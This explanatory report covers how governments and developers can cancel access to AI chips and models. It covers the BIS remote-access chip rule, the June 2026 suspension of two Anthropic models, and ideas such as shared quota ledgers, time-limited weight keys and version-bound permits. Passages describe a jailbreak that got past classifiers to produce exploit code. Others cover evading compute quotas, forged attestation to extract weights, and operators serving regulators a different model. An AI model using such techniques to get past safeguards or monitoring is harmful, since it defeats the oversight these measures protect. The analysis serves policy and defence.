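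BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. It also covers chips already delivered, so if a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts such a service, its owner or operator must get a licence.

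This closes part of the gap left by ordinary revocation, because the permission now depends on how the owner uses the chip after delivery. But it still relies on the owner to obey. Data centres already providing such services had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a weaker threat to a data centre that doesn't need more US chips.

BIS also maintains that its rules had prohibited this kind of rental since October 2023, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, so companies that relied on the earlier advice might never have had permission. Applying a rule retroactively can support penalties, but it can't undo computing that has already been done. It also gives honest companies a reason to doubt any permission that BIS hasn't put in a licence. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought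 it needed one, so its authority to make this rule may be open to challenge.

### Counting what a customer uses

The rule on remote access sets a compute quota of 12,000,000 "total processing performance" (TPP) for each restricted company, at a single data centre or across linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The limit therefore comes to 750 H100s, which matches the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

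Cloud providers can count this easily, since they already record which chips each customer rents, and for how long, for billing. But TPP measures speed, not total work. A company that stayed at the limit, with 750 chips running at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 386 days without needing a licence. To limit the total, a provider would also have to multiply the speed by the hours of use. It could count the chips as running at full speed, which overstates the work, or measure the work itself, which requires looking more closely at what the customer is doing.

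A customer's simplest way around a quota is to open several accounts. If the provider counts each account separately, seven subsidiaries with 700 chips each would all look lawful. The BIS rule therefore counts chips by ultimate parent company. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train models on behalf of a restricted company. Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks work if the ownership records are accurate, but in the smuggling cases the records were falsified.

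### Three providers below the limit

Suppose a restricted company rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. Each provider checks the company's identity, adds up its accounts and gets

700 × 16,000 = 11.2 million TPP

which is below the limit. Together the three are supplying 33.6 million, almost three times the limit. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, one provider's chips would take about 413 days to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but all 2,100 would take about 138.

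Using all the chips for one training run is hard because they must constantly exchange results, and connections between data centres are slow. If the company did link the three sites, they would probably count as one under the rule. Katten lists sharing resources or balancing workloads among the things that make data centres "linked". But a provider might not know about the other sites, since an ordinary customer using 700 chips gives it little reason to suspect anything. The supplier's duty depends on its "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

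The company could also avoid slow connections by giving each provider a different stage of the work. Suppose that a regulator limited the total computing for any one model to 10<sup>25</sup> operations:

| Provider | Stage | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | Generating training data | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| B | Main training | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| C | Further training on difficult tasks | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
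| Total | | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Each provider sees a job well below the limit, and only files pass between the providers. The regulator would have to decide whether generating the data counts toward the total, which is exactly 10<sup>25</sup> without it.

### What a shared ledger would need

The providers could catch both kinds of splitting with a shared ledger of how much of its quota each customer has used. It would work like the central spent list for one-time tokens, except that each entry would subtract an amount from the customer's remaining quota.

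Providers would have to reserve capacity in the ledger before they started a job. If provider A reserves 11.2 million TPP for the company, 0.8 million remains, enough for 50 more chips. If provider B then requests another 11.2 million, the ledger rejects the request. The ledger also has to handle requests one at a time, because three providers checking the balance at the same moment would all see the full 12 million available.

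Reports after the fact would be much weaker. The BIS rule requires monthly reports on certain shipments to US-owned data centres, listing the buyer, chip type and quantity. Those reports can show where chips went but not who rented them. Even if providers reported rentals monthly, the company in the example could use all 2,100 chips for up to 30 days before anyone added up the figures. In that time it could perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

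Resellers can cause chips to be counted twice. If provider A rents 700 chips to a reseller and the reseller rents them to the company, both might enter the same chips in the ledger, which would then show 1,400. Each reservation therefore needs an identifier that stays with the chips through every resale. The provider has to release the reservation when a rental ends, and a dishonest provider could release it early while the customer kept using the chips.

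To enforce a limit on each model, the ledger also has to link the stages of its training. Provider B could record a fingerprint of the model when its stage ends, and C could look it up before continuing. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a customer could download the model from B, alter it slightly and present it to C as new. To prevent this, C would have to refuse any partly trained model without a record, or assume that its training had already used a large amount of compute. Either rule would inconvenience customers who start from models that others have published.

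Cloud companies would be reluctant to show rivals who their customers are. The ledger could return only "yes" or "no" to each request, but a provider could still work out a customer's remaining quota by requesting different amounts. Anonymous credentials would hide more, but they would make it harder to recognise that two customers are subsidiaries of the same parent.

A ledger counts only the chips whose owners take part. A provider in a country that rejects the scheme could rent out as many chips as it liked, and a company that had smuggled 5,000 chips into its own building would have no reason to report them.

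## Cases of cancelled permission to deploy a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied the export rules it uses for chips to two AI models that were already on sale. Their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for all its customers within hours. It could do this because the models ran on servers owned by Anthropic and its cloud partners, whereas Nvidia's chips in China had kept running after the rules changed because they were in their buyers' buildings.

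### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

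Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's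 own foreign employees. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. (The law firm behind Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately.)

Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but his letter didn't mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 18 days offline. It had been on sale for three days before that.

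### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. Every other model it asked to reproduce the exploit code succeeded, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government hasn't published evidence against them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

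Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account of CAISI's view is accurate, it weakens the case for the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such work.

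### What an "is informed" letter does

The letter was an "is informed" letter. BIS normally changes export rules by publishing them for everyone, but this type of letter lets it privately notify a single company that the company now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement applies at once. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said BIS can issue them without the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary licence application involves.

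Lutnick's letter created a licence requirement that Anthropic could not immediately meet. It did not formally cancel any permission, because Anthropic had never needed a licence to serve its models. The H20 chip lost its market in China the same way.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to base a worldwide ban on this rule. The second is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice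 process that goes with this power.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order also treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export by Anthropic. Under US rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Under BIS's opinions on remote use from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that is not an export.

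Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which relies on distillation. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away much of what the model can do. The essay's counter-argument is that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export.

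Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer that helps somebody build a cyberweapon might itself be "technology", which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That would support a ban on those answers. He thinks the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block such answers, which the two sides disputed.

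*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that, if a jailbreak could give foreigners hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This makes sense where a few days' delay could do lasting harm. It is less convincing if other companies still sell models with the same abilities, and BIS reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

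No court had ruled on any of this when the order ended. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a judge had much less reason to decide the question.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address suggests which country a customer is in, but it doesn't reveal citizenship. Blocking foreign addresses would have stopped an American on holiday in Spain and let through a Spanish engineer working in Texas, whom the order covered.

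The letter allowed no violations, so asking users to declare their nationality would not have been enough if any of them lied. If a service had 100 million foreign users and 1% of them lied, it would commit a million violations. Checking passports would be more accurate, but nobody could check that many in an evening.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that business customers add a further problem. Many companies build a model into their own products or let software agents call it automatically. Legion, based in San Jose, has developers in Canada. If a request from one of them goes through a company server in California, the model's operator may see only an American customer with a valid account.

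The second letter avoided the problem by exempting every organisation on an attached list, along with its foreign employees, so Anthropic had to check only which organisation an account belonged to. A cancellation can distinguish between users only by facts that the operator can verify. A regulator who wants the option of excluding one nationality would have to make operators verify every user's nationality in advance, which would considerably reduce ordinary users' privacy even if the regulator never issued such an order.

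An order limited to cybersecurity requests would not have affected most customers, because Fable 5's classifiers already sorted requests by subject. But officials complained that someone had bypassed those classifiers.

### Speed, reasons and appeal

The shutdown took only a few hours and covered partner platforms, such as Amazon's cloud service, as well as Anthropic's own. But the government had no way to switch the models off remotely. Anthropic turned them off because it feared the penalties and wanted to keep doing business in the United States. A developer willing to defy the order could have left its servers running until somebody seized them or cut the power.

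Turning the models back on took much longer, partly because nobody had said what conditions had to be met. The 12 June letter gave no details of the security concern. An official told Axios at the time that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he instead cited promises by Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic had the power to meet these conditions, but not the one the official had described. The members of Congress had asked on 18 June what the criteria for lifting the order were and who would decide.

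Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter doesn't define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the promises are secret, so customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is.

Courts can review such decisions, but slowly, so an order that lasts 18 days can take effect and end before a court rules. In March 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute over military uses of its models. A federal judge temporarily blocked the measures and in August found them "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a related case about a different rule, a divided appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Claude.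 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

The order also affected companies that had received no letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. An executive order signed on 2 June had described cooperation before a release as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by NDTV Profit (2026) that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

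Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports the principle that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

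The Commission can first demand documents and test the model itself, then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the case. Lutnick's deal with Anthropic was broadly similar, but it was made in a letter that its author can withdraw. European providers also have a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can shorten this in an emergency.

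The Act defines withdrawal and recall for complete AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while recall means getting back or disabling what customers already have. The two have nearly the same effect for a hosted model, but if a model runs on customers' machines, only a recall would stop its use, and the provider may have no way to carry one out.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used the power in its first four months. The power seems best suited to a provider that stays in contact while officials build a case over weeks or months. It would be harder to use against a newly discovered jailbreak.

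### Withdrawing approval in California and China

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies designated by the state's Attorney General certify AI models. These bodies would have to decertify a model that no longer met their standards, and the Attorney General could revoke a body's designation. Certification would be voluntary, and its main benefit would be protection in lawsuits over injury or damage, so a developer that lost certification could keep selling the model but would face a greater risk of being sued.

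China requires companies to complete a security assessment and then register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice the registration works like a permit, since a company can't lawfully offer such a service to the public without it. Under the 2022 rules on algorithms that govern registration, the internet regulator can revoke a registration that a company obtained with false information. The regulator also cancels the registration of a company that has lost its business licence for serious violations. Under separate rules from 2023, officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation.

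All of these powers apply to a company. The company needs its own technical means to stop a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

### Releasing the key to a model for a day at a time

Some customers, such as banks and armed forces, want to run a model in their own buildings so that their data never leaves. A developer can keep some control over these copies by encrypting the weights and lending out the key for short periods to machines that pass attestation. In a typical design it would work like this:

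1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file. The customer can copy this file freely, because it's useless without the key.
2. The customer's server starts the developer's approved software inside a TEE that covers both the main processor and the AI chips. The software creates a fresh key pair, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The server attests to the developer's key service in reply to a nonce, and includes the new public key.
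4. The key service checks the attestation and confirms that the customer's permission is still in force.
5. It encrypts the key to the weights with the server's public key, adds an expiry time, signs the message and sends it. Only the TEE can open it.
6. The software decrypts the weights into protected memory and begins answering questions.
7. Before the time runs out, the server repeats steps 3 to 5. If the key service refuses, the software erases the key and the weights when the time is up.

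Suppose each release lasts 24 hours and servers renew after 16. When the developer cancels a permission, the customer can continue for between 8 and 24 hours. An honest customer can ride out a network failure of at least 8 hours. If the server restarts, it loses the key along with everything else in its working memory and has to ask again, so the owner gains nothing by restoring an old disk. (That changes if the designers let the server save the key on disk for restarts without a connection. They would then need a counter that can't go down.)

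The key is a number that will always open that file, and only the approved software enforces the time limit. As with chip licences, an owner who controls the clock could extend that limit, and an owner whose allowance is measured in words could save it for later.

For the same reason, a single leak is permanent. An attacker who forges an attestation, as researchers did in 2025 with less than $1,000 of equipment, can obtain the key on an ordinary computer and save the decrypted weights. Changing the key afterwards protects only future versions. The risk also grows with the number of customers. If 200 customers each hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

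1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%

Giving each customer a different key might help the developer trace the leak, but all the keys open the same weights.

This arrangement is therefore useful for cutting off customers who have stopped paying or lost their approval and who wouldn't break into their own servers. A developer worried about a hostile government would do better to keep the weights in its home country and offer the model only as a service.

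### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Download sites can delete the file, which makes it harder to find, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using and sharing it.

In 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it intended to share only with researchers it approved individually. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the weights kept circulating, so Meta could no longer control who had them by granting or refusing permission.

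The Biden administration's January 2025 export control on model weights exempted published ones. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the exemption to the practical impossibility of containing weights once they are public. The Trump administration never enforced the control on unpublished weights. BIS removed it in November 2026 as part of its rule on remote access to chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

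A ban can still reduce the use of a model whose weights have been published. Cloud companies, app stores and large employers would probably stop offering or using it, and it would lose most of its ordinary users. But the people who most worry a government are also the least likely to comply.

Models derived from a banned model are also hard to recognise. Fine-tuning a model (training it a little further for a new purpose) produces a new file, so a search for exact copies of the banned model won't find it. A distilled model is even harder to recognise, because it is trained only on the original's answers and needn't contain any of its weights.

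Developers can train other models on a hosted model's answers, and those models can remain in use after the hosted model is switched off. Fable 5 was available for about three days before the order. In that time, a company with 1,000 accounts, each asking one question a minute, could have collected 4.3 million answers. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but switching off Fable 5 would not have erased answers already collected. Operators can make collecting them harder by limiting how fast new accounts may ask questions and by looking for accounts that behave alike.

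### Tying a permit to one version

A developer that gets approval for one model could change the model and keep using the same approval, which is a kind of replay. To prevent this, the regulator has to specify what it approved precisely enough for somebody to notice a substitution.

A product name is the weakest way to identify the model an order covers, because the developer chooses it. Lutnick's order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Anthropic now sells a successor under its own identifier. If an order covers only the exact name, a developer can avoid it by releasing a slightly different model under a new name. If it covers a whole family of models, it may also block a version that fixes the fault. Many customers' software requests a general name that the operator can redirect to a new version at any time, so customers may not know which version they're using.

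A fingerprint of the weights is much harder to evade, but the June case shows what it leaves out:

| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 from 1 July | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Shared | Apparently unchanged | Shared |
| Safeguards | Original classifiers | Improved classifier | Fewer |
| Users | The public | The public | Selected organisations |

A permit that specified only the weights would probably have covered all three as the same model. It would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to the public, and it would not have distinguished the version that alarmed officials in June from the one they accepted.

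The permit therefore has to cover the whole system. The developer could compute a fingerprint of each part and then a fingerprint of the list:

permit fingerprint = Hash(weights, classifiers, instructions to the model, rules for blocked requests)

The regulator should make each permit valid for only one system. It should also number its permits and accept only the latest. Otherwise the developer could lawfully go back to an approved version with a known jailbreak, much as a device's owner can reinstall old firmware.

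Developers often need to change classifiers within hours of learning about a new jailbreak. Under a rule this strict, the safeguards would stay broken while officials reviewed each change. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem for AI-based medical devices by letting makers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including the tests that each change must pass. An AI permit could similarly require the weights to stay the same but let the developer strengthen the classifiers without further approval, as long as it reported each change and the new version still blocked everything on an agreed test.

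Fine-tuning is harder to fit into such a plan because even a little of it can remove a model's safeguards. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so measuring computing won't detect it, but a fingerprint would.

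Someone also has to check that the operator is running the approved version. Outsiders who use a hosted model see only its name and its answers. The operator's servers could attest to the permit fingerprint in reply to a nonce, but the operator owns those servers and could attack them. A regulator with its own copy of the approved system could instead send secret test questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with its copy's. If the model's answers vary randomly, the regulator would need many questions to spot a small change. It would also need accounts that the operator couldn't recognise, or the operator could use the approved version for the regulator and another for everybody else.
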